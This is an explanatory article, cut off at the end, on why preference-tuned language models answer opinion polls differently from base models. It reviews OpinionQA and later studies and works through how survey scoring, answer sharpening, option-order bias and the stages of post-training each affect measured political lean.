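# Why Preference-Tuned Language Models Give Different Opinions from Base Models: The Candidate Causes

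## The survey finding that tuned models answer differently

Large language models answer opinion polls differently after their developers turn them into assistants. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and reply as an assistant. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on tuned models.

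The best-known evidence is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which put nearly 1,500 questions from American polls to nine models. Base models' opinions were closest to those of moderate and lower-income Americans, while those of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. The cause of this difference is hard to identify, partly because tuning takes several steps, each with its own people, data and rules.

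### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training starts with a large body of text, much of it from the internet. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure raises the probability of the token that came next. The resulting base model continues documents, so it may follow a survey question with an answer, another question or a newspaper's commentary on the poll, depending on what its training text makes likely.

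The developer then begins post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into a tuned one. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators, whom the developer pays to write or judge responses, write good replies to sample requests, and the model trains to imitate those replies. The learning rule is still next-token prediction, and only the training text has changed.

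Next, the model produces two or more responses to the same request, and an annotator marks the best one, usually with the developer's written guidelines at hand. An annotator who compares two replies about gun laws might prefer one for its clarity, politeness, length or politics, but the data include only the choice, not the reason for it.

From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and a response and returns a single number. The standard recipe ties the numbers to the choices like this:

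P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The predicted chance that annotators pick A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and about 88% when it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Preference optimisation then uses the scores to train the assistant. The model responds to a fresh batch of requests, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. To keep the model from drifting too far from its SFT version, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the SFT version's and β sets the penalty's strength. A later method, DPO (direct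 preference optimisation), optimises the same objective directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Some developers also have a model compare responses using a written list of principles, in place of an annotator's judgement.

Survey papers often call this whole sequence "human feedback tuning". Santurkar and colleagues count a model as "HF-tuned" if a company adapted it by supervised or reinforcement learning. They list text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as products of supervised fine-tuning on responses that people had written, and text-davinci-003 as a product of reinforcement learning. So a gap between base models and "human feedback" models does not show that annotators' preferences in particular caused it. The example responses, the guidelines, the reward model or the optimisation could each have changed the answers.

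### OpinionQA and its score

Santurkar and colleagues measured this with OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of about 10,000 people in the United States. The topics include guns, abortion, automation, family life and trust in science. The human answers to each question give an opinion distribution, the share of people who chose each option. Pew also records respondents' traits, such as age, education, income, religion and political ideology, so the researchers could compute the same shares for 60 groups defined by these traits.

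The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Four were base models (ada, davinci, j1-grande and j1-jumbo). The other five had gone through some form of post-training.

The researchers give each model a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:", then read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. They compare the "Refused" option separately and rescale the other probabilities to sum to one. The paper illustrates this with text-davinci-003, under a prompt that casts it as a Democrat, and a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the two remaining options, or about 55%, 45% and almost zero. For the main results, the prompt mentions no group, so that the answers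 show the model's default.

A measure that compares a model's distribution with a human one has to account for the order of the options. If every respondent chose "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is closer than one that puts it all on "not at all", yet common measures such as Kullback–Leibler divergence rate the two as equally wrong. The researchers therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance (WD). If the options are numbered 1 to 4 and the probabilities are piles of sand on those numbers, WD is the least work (sand times distance) needed to turn one set of piles into the other. In this example, WD is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second.

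The representativeness score turns this distance into a number between 0 and 1:

score = average over all questions of [ 1 − WD(model, people) / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of options, not counting the refusal. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means the worst possible mismatch. When the last option is a hedge such as "neither good nor bad", the researchers place it at the mean of the other positions. "People" can be the whole US sample or one group, so each model gets one overall score and 60 group scores.

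Suppose people divide (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) across a question's four options, while a model answers (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0). If the options are ordered, the distance between the two distributions is the sum of the gaps between their running totals. The totals are 0.40 and 0.99 after the first option, a gap of 0.59. They are 0.70 and 1.00 after the second, a gap of 0.30, and 0.90 and 1.00 after the third, a gap of 0.10. The distance is therefore 0.99, and the score is 1 − 0.99/3 = 0.67. The model loses a third of the available score even though it agrees with people on the most popular answer.

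### What the nine models answered

No model matched the public's opinions well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US population as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models matched the population about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

The base models had much the same profile. They came closest to people who were moderate, had low incomes and belonged to Protestant or Roman Catholic churches, perhaps, Santurkar and colleagues suggest, because all of them had trained on snapshots of the same internet. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, high-income, well-educated and often non-religious people, a profile that resembles the annotators whom OpenAI had described in its InstructGPT paper. The group scores for one base and one tuned model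 from each company show how the order changed:

| Group | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
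| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.789 |

From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score for very conservative people fell from 0.772 to 0.661, and the score for liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721. The tuned model matched every group less well, partly because it puts nearly all its probability on one option even where people are divided, but its score fell about half as much for liberals as for the very conservative. The "move towards liberals" is therefore a change in ranking. Davinci also matched the poorest and least educated groups better than the richest and most educated, and text-davinci-003 reversed both orders.

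The ranking does not depend on the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, the very conservative score went from 0.792 to 0.639 and the liberal score from 0.782 to 0.708, a slightly wider split than before. The ranking does depend on the topic, and on religion both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives.

One weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI did not make text-davinci-003 from davinci. According to the paper's list of models, it is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which is based on a different model, code-davinci-002. The fall from 0.772 to 0.661 therefore combines the effect of post-training with the effect of any differences between davinci and code-davinci-002.

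AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, still came closest to moderate, low-income and less educated people, as the base models did, and its scores hardly dropped. Santurkar and colleagues treat it as behaving like a base model, which is fair for income and education but only half true for ideology. The base model j1-grande scored 0.019 higher for very conservative people than for liberals, and the tuned one scored 0.010 lower. That shift of 0.029 is in the same direction as OpenAI's and half its size (0.058). A footnote in the paper says AI21 published so little about its models that j1-grande may itself have had instruction tuning, in which case the pair would compare two tuned models. Even so, AI21's results differed a good deal from OpenAI's, which is a reason not to treat post-training as having one fixed effect.

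### What newer comparisons find

All nine of these models are long out of date, and researchers have since repeated the comparison on others. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest version, because it compares each base model with the tuned model from its own family. The researchers gave both versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer. They placed these answers on a left–right scale derived from the human respondents.

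On that scale, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in 2022. The base models scored near the centre, except for Llama in 2022 at −1.73, and the tuned models clustered around −2.75. Between the base and tuned versions, Qwen moved left by 3.4 points on the 2022 questions, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6. The tuned models also answered more consistently, taking the liberal side on question after question where the base models had given a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Because the method keeps only the most frequent answer, the result shows which side the answers favour but not how the probability spreads over the options.

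Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan pattern or strongly amplifies it. The evidence for these three families is good, but three is a small sample. It also doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, since the tuned versions had been through all of it. The researchers had to drop a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its base version chose the first option on every question. A centrist score from a base model might sometimes reflect habits of this kind more than a balanced mix of opinions.

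*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar case. The base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and the tuned version answered "no" to 1,156 of them. For Llama 70B, by contrast, the average probability of "yes" fell only slightly, from 55.2% to 50.4%, but the standard deviation rose from 9 points to 41. The base model gave "yes" a probability slightly above one half on nearly every question, while the tuned model gave a high probability to either "yes" or "no".

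Free-text answers show the same leftward shift as multiple-choice answers, but with more noise. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave eleven base and tuned models 89 statements from the World Values Survey, its European counterpart and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, using 30 wordings. A classifier sorted the 88,110 responses into agreement, disagreement and neutrality. Some wordings reversed a statement's political meaning, so that a model that agreed with everything would show no lean. Tuned models generally leaned further left than base models. The size of the lean often changed with the wording, and the Political Compass Test exaggerated it for some models, including GPT-3.5.

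*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), however, cites earlier work by Feng and colleagues as finding that post-training shifts political leanings relatively little. The paper compared models' views on US Supreme Court cases with the text they trained on, and found no significant correlation between OLMo's leanings and the stances in its post-training data. That null result is weak, because the SFT data held relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the comparison data for only 10. Models could also learn political leanings from pre-training data, which contains 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as post-training datasets, according to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025).

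On balance, the newer studies support a leftward shift on American and Western European questions for most of the families tested, but they don't settle how large it is. Researchers can compare a tuned model with its own base version only when they have access to both, which rules out the closed commercial models in these studies. Aldahoul and colleagues surveyed 43 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but compared base and tuned versions for only three open families.

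### The candidate causes

Five of the proposed explanations look to the people, rules and rewards of post-training, and two rivals look elsewhere.

- Annotators have opinions of their own, which enter the model through the responses they write and the responses they choose.
- Developers set out in guidelines, content policies and constitutions what a good response is, and these rules favour some stances over others.
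- Reward models give higher scores to responses with a particular political lean, and preference optimisation carries that lean into the assistant.
- Post-training rewards hedging, neutral answers and refusals on contested subjects, and this changes which options a model picks in a survey.
- A tuned model takes on the character of a helpful AI assistant by default and answers the survey as that character would.
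- The format of the questions and the way researchers read the answers affect base and tuned models differently, so that some of the gap arises in the measurement.
- The text in the training data already carries political leanings, which post-training brings out or adds to.

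## Three changes that one survey score mixes together

Testing these causes requires knowing how the answers changed. A tuned model can move towards liberals on the representativeness score because it switched sides on some questions. The score also moves if the model becomes more certain of answers it already favoured, or if it stops taking sides. Annotators' political views could explain a switch of sides, but a model can become more certain without any political influence.

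### Lean, concentration and non-commitment

A model's lean is the side of an issue to which it gives more probability. If two options on a question about gun laws favour stricter laws and two oppose them, the lean is the side whose options have the larger total. A model that goes from 60% to 90% on the same side has kept its lean.

Concentration is how far the probability is piled on one option, whichever option that is. The largest single probability is one measure of it. Another is normalised entropy, which falls as concentration rises:

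normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_N ln p_N) / ln N

Normalised entropy is 1 when all N options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. It is 0.97 for a split of 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.08 for a split of 0.99 to 0.01.

Non-commitment is the share of probability a model puts on options that take no side, such as "maybe", "neither" or a refusal. A model that puts 0.99 on "neither" is both highly concentrated and non-committal.

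A hypothetical question can illustrate how each of these three changes moves the score. Suppose the options are "agree", "maybe" and "disagree", and 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives agree, while the rest of both groups disagree.

| Model's answers (agree / maybe / disagree) | What changed | Score with liberals | Score with conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0 / 0.40 | (starting point) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
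| 0.99 / 0 / 0.01 | concentration | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 / 0 / 0.60 | lean | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.20 | non-commitment | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The base model in the top row gives "agree" a probability of 60%, midway between the liberals' 70% and the conservatives' 50%, so it is equally close to both groups. After sharpening to 99%, it is 29 points from the liberals and 49 from the conservatives. It now looks liberal, although it favoured "agree" all along and both of its scores have fallen. In the third row, the model really does switch sides, which produces a gap of the same size (0.20) in the conservatives' favour. Moving half the probability to "maybe" lowers both scores equally.

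Sharpening has no political direction of its own. If more conservatives than liberals had agreed with the base model's favoured answer, the same change would have made the model look conservative. Sharpening can produce a liberal profile across OpinionQA's 1,498 questions only if the base model already favoured, even slightly, answers that are more popular with liberals.

Santurkar and colleagues drop refusals before they compute the score, so a model that gives 0.06 to "agree", 0.04 to "disagree" and 0.90 to "Refused" gets the same score as one that gives 0.6 to "agree" and 0.4 to "disagree" and never refuses. They report refusal rates separately, at 13.7% for davinci, 2.0% for text-davinci-003 and 1.5% for people. Davinci's higher rate may mean little, since a model that spread its probability evenly over five letters would give "Refused" 20%. The rate was lower in the tuned model, so a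 rise in refusals did not cause the changes in this survey, though tuned models may behave differently in open conversation.

### A lower score with every group

From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score fell for all five ideological groups. The average drop was 0.080, and the smallest was 0.053, for liberals. If the model had only shifted towards liberals' opinions, their score should have risen, so something else must have lowered it.

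The obvious candidate is the concentration of probability on one option. Text-davinci-003 typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99, and its approval of Joe Biden exceeded 99%, a level that no large group of voters reaches. When a model puts all its probability on one option, its distance from a group is the average distance between that option and the group's answers. Text-davinci-003's score of 0.721 with liberals therefore means that their answers were, on average, about 28% of the scale's length from its own, compared with about 34% for very conservative people. Davinci's scores can't be read this way because it spread its probability over several options.

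Santurkar and colleagues tested whether text-davinci-003 was truly unrepresentative or had collapsed onto the most popular, or "modal", answers of certain groups. They sharpened the human answers with temperature scaling, which raises each option's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. They set T to 0.001, which makes the power 1,000, so a group split 55 to 45 becomes one in which practically everybody gives the majority answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the modal views of liberals and moderates, unlike the other models.

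This comparison solves part of the problem in the invented example. If 55% of conservatives had agreed instead of 50%, "agree" would be the modal answer of both groups, and the sharpened model would match both almost perfectly, so it would no longer look liberal. The two groups' scores on the modal measure can differ only where their most popular answers differ, so a better match with liberals is evidence of lean.

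But the measure also treats a majority of 51% like one of 95%. And it shows where text-davinci-003 ended up, not how far post-training moved it. Measuring that shift would require sharpening davinci's answers by the same method and checking whose modal views they match. If davinci's favoured answers already matched those of liberals, post-training may have done little more than make the model give those answers almost every time.

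### Why preference optimisation can sharpen answers

The mathematics of preference optimisation gives a reason to expect sharpening. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model, usually the SFT version, gives to response y, π(y) for the tuned model's probability and r(y) for the reward. For a single request, the average reward minus the KL penalty, which training tries to maximise, is

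Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], with Σ π(y) = 1

The proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) is short. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to each π(y) and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the optimum:

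π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The ideal tuned model multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. If all responses have the same reward, the probabilities stay the same. If response A has a higher reward than response B, the odds of A over B are multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), which is very large when β is small.

Suppose the reference model is evenly divided between two answers, A and B, and 60% of annotators prefer A. A reward model that fits these choices gives A a reward 0.405 higher than B, the natural logarithm of 60/40. With β at 0.1, the optimally tuned model's odds of picking A rise from 1 to about 58, so it picks A 98% of the time. Lean and concentration can also change together. If the reference model picks A 60% of the time but only 40% of annotators prefer it, the optimally tuned model picks A less than 3% of the time.

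The reference model's imbalance also carries over to the tuned model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, with two responses and β at 1, the tuned probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times the share of annotators who prefer it. If the reference model gives one answer 99% probability and annotators are evenly split, the tuned model still gives it 99%. The paper calls the extreme case, in which the minority opinion disappears, "preference collapse".

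Sharpening can also come from a reward that has nothing to do with politics. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer text that feels familiar and predictable, and they use the log-probability under a base model as a stand-in for that familiarity. The reward then has two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

The first part is how well the response does its job, and α is the weight that annotators give to typicality. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

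π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When several responses do the job equally well, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the reference probability raised to a power above 1, which increases the lead of the response that was already most likely under the reference model. A power of 2 turns a split of 0.6 to 0.4 into 0.69 to 0.31, a power of 5 gives 0.88 to 0.12, and a power of 11 gives 0.99 to 0.01.

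*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) covers the case where the reward is only the model's own log-probability. In that case α is 1 and the power is 1 + 1/β, which is 11 when β is 0.1. The sharpened model in the invented example could therefore come from a reward with no political content.

To test whether real annotators have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same request and had the same correctness rating, but the one with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an error of about 0.07.

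That is decent evidence for some preference for typical text, though predictable text may be clearer, and clarity is part of helpfulness. The estimates use the average per-token log-probability of whole replies, so we can't simply put them into the formula to predict how concentrated a model's poll answers will be.

Sharpening whole replies can also change which short answer is most likely. Suppose a model starts its reply with "No" 60% of the time and continues in ten equally likely ways, and starts with "Yes" 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. Each "No" reply has a probability of 0.06, and the single "Yes" reply has a probability of 0.40. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them raises "Yes" to 82%, whereas doing the same to the first-word probabilities alone would lower it to 31%. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that sharpening whole responses favours first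 tokens with more predictable continuations, compared with sharpening each token separately. A typicality bias could therefore shift a model's survey answers towards one side of an issue if that side has a more standard wording.

These formulas describe the optimum, but actual training stops short of it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can make collapse worse when β is small. If the model cannot reproduce the ideal distribution exactly, any gain in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, and training tends to narrow to fewer and fewer successful outputs.

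Experiments on tuned models also find extreme concentration. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts that required an even spread. On some prompts, the favoured option led by odds of more than a million to one. The paper attributes this concentration to post-training for instruction-following. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's outputs can also be more varied than the human data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

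### What the scores of base models measure

Base models have the opposite problem, since their answers may be spread too evenly across the options to express any opinion. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 base and tuned models 25 questions from the American Community Survey and measured the answers as in OpinionQA. This yearly US Census Bureau survey collects facts such as sex, income and health insurance, not political opinions. The true distribution of answers is known from about 3.2 million people, which makes faults in the method easier to spot.

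The base models' answers depended little on the question. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female when the survey asks their sex, while most answer "no" when it asks whether they gave birth in the past year. Yet each model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions.

The models' answers depended heavily on the letters in front of the options. The researchers reordered the answers in every possible way while keeping the letters in place, and averaged the probability of "A". An unbiased model would give A an average of 1/k on a question with k options, so they counted any excess as "A-bias". All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Reversing the options on the question about sex made GPT-2's answers imply a population with far too many women.

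This is probably because "A" often begins English sentences. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models favoured "I". Using letters of similar frequency as labels, such as R, S and N, somewhat weakened the preference for particular labels, but the models showed a stronger preference for particular positions in the list.

Averaging a model's answers over all the orders cancels both kinds of bias. After this adjustment, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1, regardless of model size or question, so they had almost no steady preference for one answer over another. They could still have favoured one answer strongly in any single ordering. For example, a model that always picks A, whatever it stands for, also gets an entropy of 1 after averaging, because each answer appears as A equally often.

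Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were generally still more evenly spread than the census population's. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the census, but they were closer to it than to a uniform spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that splits its answers evenly scores higher with groups that are more evenly divided. In the invented example, a model at 0.5 would score 1.0 with the conservatives, half of whom agree, and 0.8 with the liberals. It would also score 0.8 with a group in which only 30% agree, even though that group leans the opposite way from the liberals.

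Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. Low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics gave the most even answers within their categories, and base models had seemed to represent these groups best. Widowed people and those over 65 gave the least even answers, and every model had matched them badly. The evenness of each group's answers explains the base models' profile at least as well as the idea that they absorbed the views of internet writers similar to the groups they matched best.

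Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further and suggest that the liberal shift "could be an artifact of systematic biases" too, but the support for this is much weaker. They left OpenAI's models, in which the shift had appeared, out of their re-test on the Pew polls because of the cost. Three large tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, also did not fit the pattern before the adjustment for order. And text-davinci-003 matched the richest group better than the poorest, though it should have done the opposite, as davinci did, if evenness alone determined the scores.

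Santurkar and colleagues' checks also count against the suggestion. They shuffled each question's options once and used the same order for every model. A-bias can still affect any single question, but A should label liberal answers about as often as conservative ones, so the bias should mostly cancel out over 1,498 questions. Yet the shuffling slightly widened text-davinci-003's gap between liberals and very conservative people, and the model still matched the richest group better than the poorest, at 0.692 against 0.674.

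In another check, the researchers placed a general instruction or a sample of the answer format before each of 500 contentious questions. The scores changed somewhat, but the models mostly stayed closest to the same groups.

### How much of the liberal shift remains

These effects can explain a good part of what looked like a change of opinion. Near-even answers account for most of the base models' closeness to moderate and low-income people, so there is little reason to say that post-training replaced moderate opinions with liberal ones. The scores for all five ideological groups fell by at least 0.053, about two thirds of the average fall, and sharpening could account for this shared part. The division is rough because lean and concentration don't simply add up in the score.

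The reversed order of the groups is harder to attribute to sharpening alone. Suppose post-training had made a model certain of answers picked at random. On two-option questions, the model would score 0.5 on average with every group, because whatever share of a group chooses one option, the rest choose the other. Sharpening without any lean would therefore reduce the differences between groups. On longer scales, it would lower the scores of groups that often choose the end options, which may include very conservative people. But very liberal people probably choose those options often too, and text-davinci-003 still scored 0.711 with them, against 0.661 with the very conservative. Its answers therefore do lie closer to those of liberals, by roughly 5 or 6% of the scale's length.

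Post-training may have created this lean or only enlarged a faint one. If davinci was as even-handed as the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested, there was little to enlarge. The power of 11 that raises 0.60 to 0.99 raises 0.52 only to 0.71. Turning near-even answers into almost certain ones would take a much higher power or a reward that itself favours one side. OpenAI also didn't make text-davinci-003 from davinci, so these figures can't show whether post-training created the lean or enlarged it.

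Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison of three model families is better suited to it, and its balanced option order offsets a preference for one position. Concentration still affects the results, because only the most frequent of ten answers counted. A base model with a 55% chance of giving the liberal answer on every question would have a liberal majority on about 62% of them, if ties are split evenly, while a sharpened version would have one on nearly all. Llama's base version was already well left of centre on the 2022 questions and moved only slightly further, so post-training looks like it amplified an existing lean. Qwen moved left by more than its final distance from the centre, so it must have started slightly right of centre. Sharpening alone would have pushed it further right, so post-training moved Qwen to the other side, unless that starting position was noise from near-even answers.

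## Which stage of training moves the answers

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows the total effect of post-training, but not when the answers changed. Testing the versions in between can narrow that down. If L stands for a model's lean on some scale, the total change splits into the part that happens during SFT and the part that happens during preference optimisation:

L(final) − L(base) = [L(after SFT) − L(base)] + [L(final) − L(after SFT)]

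The stage at which a model's opinions change can rule out some causes. The reward model has no effect on the assistant until preference optimisation begins, so if a model already leans left at the end of SFT, neither the reward model nor the comparisons used to train it can have caused that lean. Timing is less useful for assessing annotators' opinions and developer rules, which affect both stages.

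The argument also has a gap, because preferences can enter through the SFT data. Some SFT datasets consist of replies from an existing assistant, and a new model that imitates them can pick up what the older assistant learned from its reward model. Annotators may also have selected the SFT examples for quality, in which case their preferences shape the data before any reward model exists.

### How supervised fine-tuning sets a stance

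In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) through both stages. They saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Each checkpoint answered 550 open-ended questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, religion and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The researchers took the questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, after removing purely factual requests.

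A checkpoint generated five replies to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. The researchers averaged these probabilities over all the replies on a topic to get a stance profile of three numbers that sum to one. If a model's profile on immigration goes from (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) to (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), its support has risen by 0.15, a change the researchers call the drift magnitude. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

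The SFT runs used two popular public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains mostly practical tasks with replies by text-davinci-003. Training on WildChat made Llama 3 3B much more neutral on immigration (+0.38), and its neutrality was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca hardly changed its neutrality (+0.01) but raised its support for immigration by 0.15.

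These shifts follow the content of the data. When the researchers labelled the relevant conversations in each dataset, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

Both models started from the same base model, so this is strong evidence that the choice of SFT data can set a model's stance. It is weaker evidence about the liberal shift. Training on WildChat mainly made the model noncommittal, while training on Alpaca made it support the topic named in the question. That is the liberal side on immigration but the conservative side on the death penalty. Alpaca's replies were supportive across topics, so the model may have learned to be agreeable more than to be liberal.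 An agreeable model would still look liberal on much of this test, because the topics include climate action, progressive economic policies and LGBTQ rights.

The starting values may also partly reflect off-topic replies. The base models saw only the question and the cue "Response:", and GPT-4o's neutral category covers any reply that avoids taking a stance, so a reply that wandered off the subject would have counted as neutral. Some of the early change during SFT could therefore come from the model learning to answer the question at all.

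Both datasets also came from OpenAI's tuned models, and OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 against a reward model. The Alpaca result shows that Llama's support rose during its SFT, before its training included any comparisons. But Llama could have copied a supportive tone that OpenAI's models had picked up from preference optimisation.

### What preference optimisation added

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further on about 61,000 comparisons from each of two public collections, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimisation). SimPO needs no reference model and trains the model to make the preferred response more probable per token than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

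They conclude that preference optimisation caused little or no drift. Their figures for UltraFeedback show the change in each part of the stance profile:

| Topic | Part of the profile | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| | oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
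| | neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| | oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change | support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| | oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Most of these changes are well below the 0.38 from SFT on WildChat, but some are too large to call "little or no drift". SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27. It raised support on immigration by 0.18, slightly more than SFT on Alpaca did.

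Neutrality fell and support rose in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm. Under DPO, much of the lost neutrality became opposition, so the model took sides more often without a clear overall lean. Under PPO and SimPO, nearly all of it became support, which is the liberal side on all three topics. Preference optimisation may therefore have given the model a modest liberal push, but the figures could equally reflect a reward for agreeing with whatever the question is about. Testing a topic such as the death penalty, where support is the conservative side, would help to separate these explanations.

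### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues explain the small shifts by the data. In most pairs, the preferred and the rejected response took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. The researchers measured this value gap as the distance between the two responses' stance profiles, where s, n and o are the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition:

gap = √[(s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²]

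The gap is 0 if the profiles are identical and about 1.41 (√2) if one response fully supports the topic and the other fully opposes it. Profiles of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) are 0.14 apart. The gap was very small for most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

DPO's training objective shows why this matters. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimises

−ln σ( β × { ln[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − ln[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] } )

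Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), π is the model in training and π₀ is its SFT version. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both responses argue for more immigration, shifting probability from one to the other leaves the model about as favourable to immigration as before. The same limit applies to a reward model, which can't learn to score a difference that its comparisons don't contain.

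A small gap doesn't rule out a political effect, though. The distance has no sign, so it can't show whether the preferred responses were slightly more liberal on average or whether the small differences cancelled out. If the differences all ran in the same direction, their effects could accumulate during training, and a small β would magnify the result. The average signed difference on each topic would be a better test, and so would the same measurement on the comparisons that companies such as OpenAI keep private.

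Bhatia and colleagues also tested what happens when the gap is large. They had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics. They then made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supportive response was always preferred and one in which it was always rejected.

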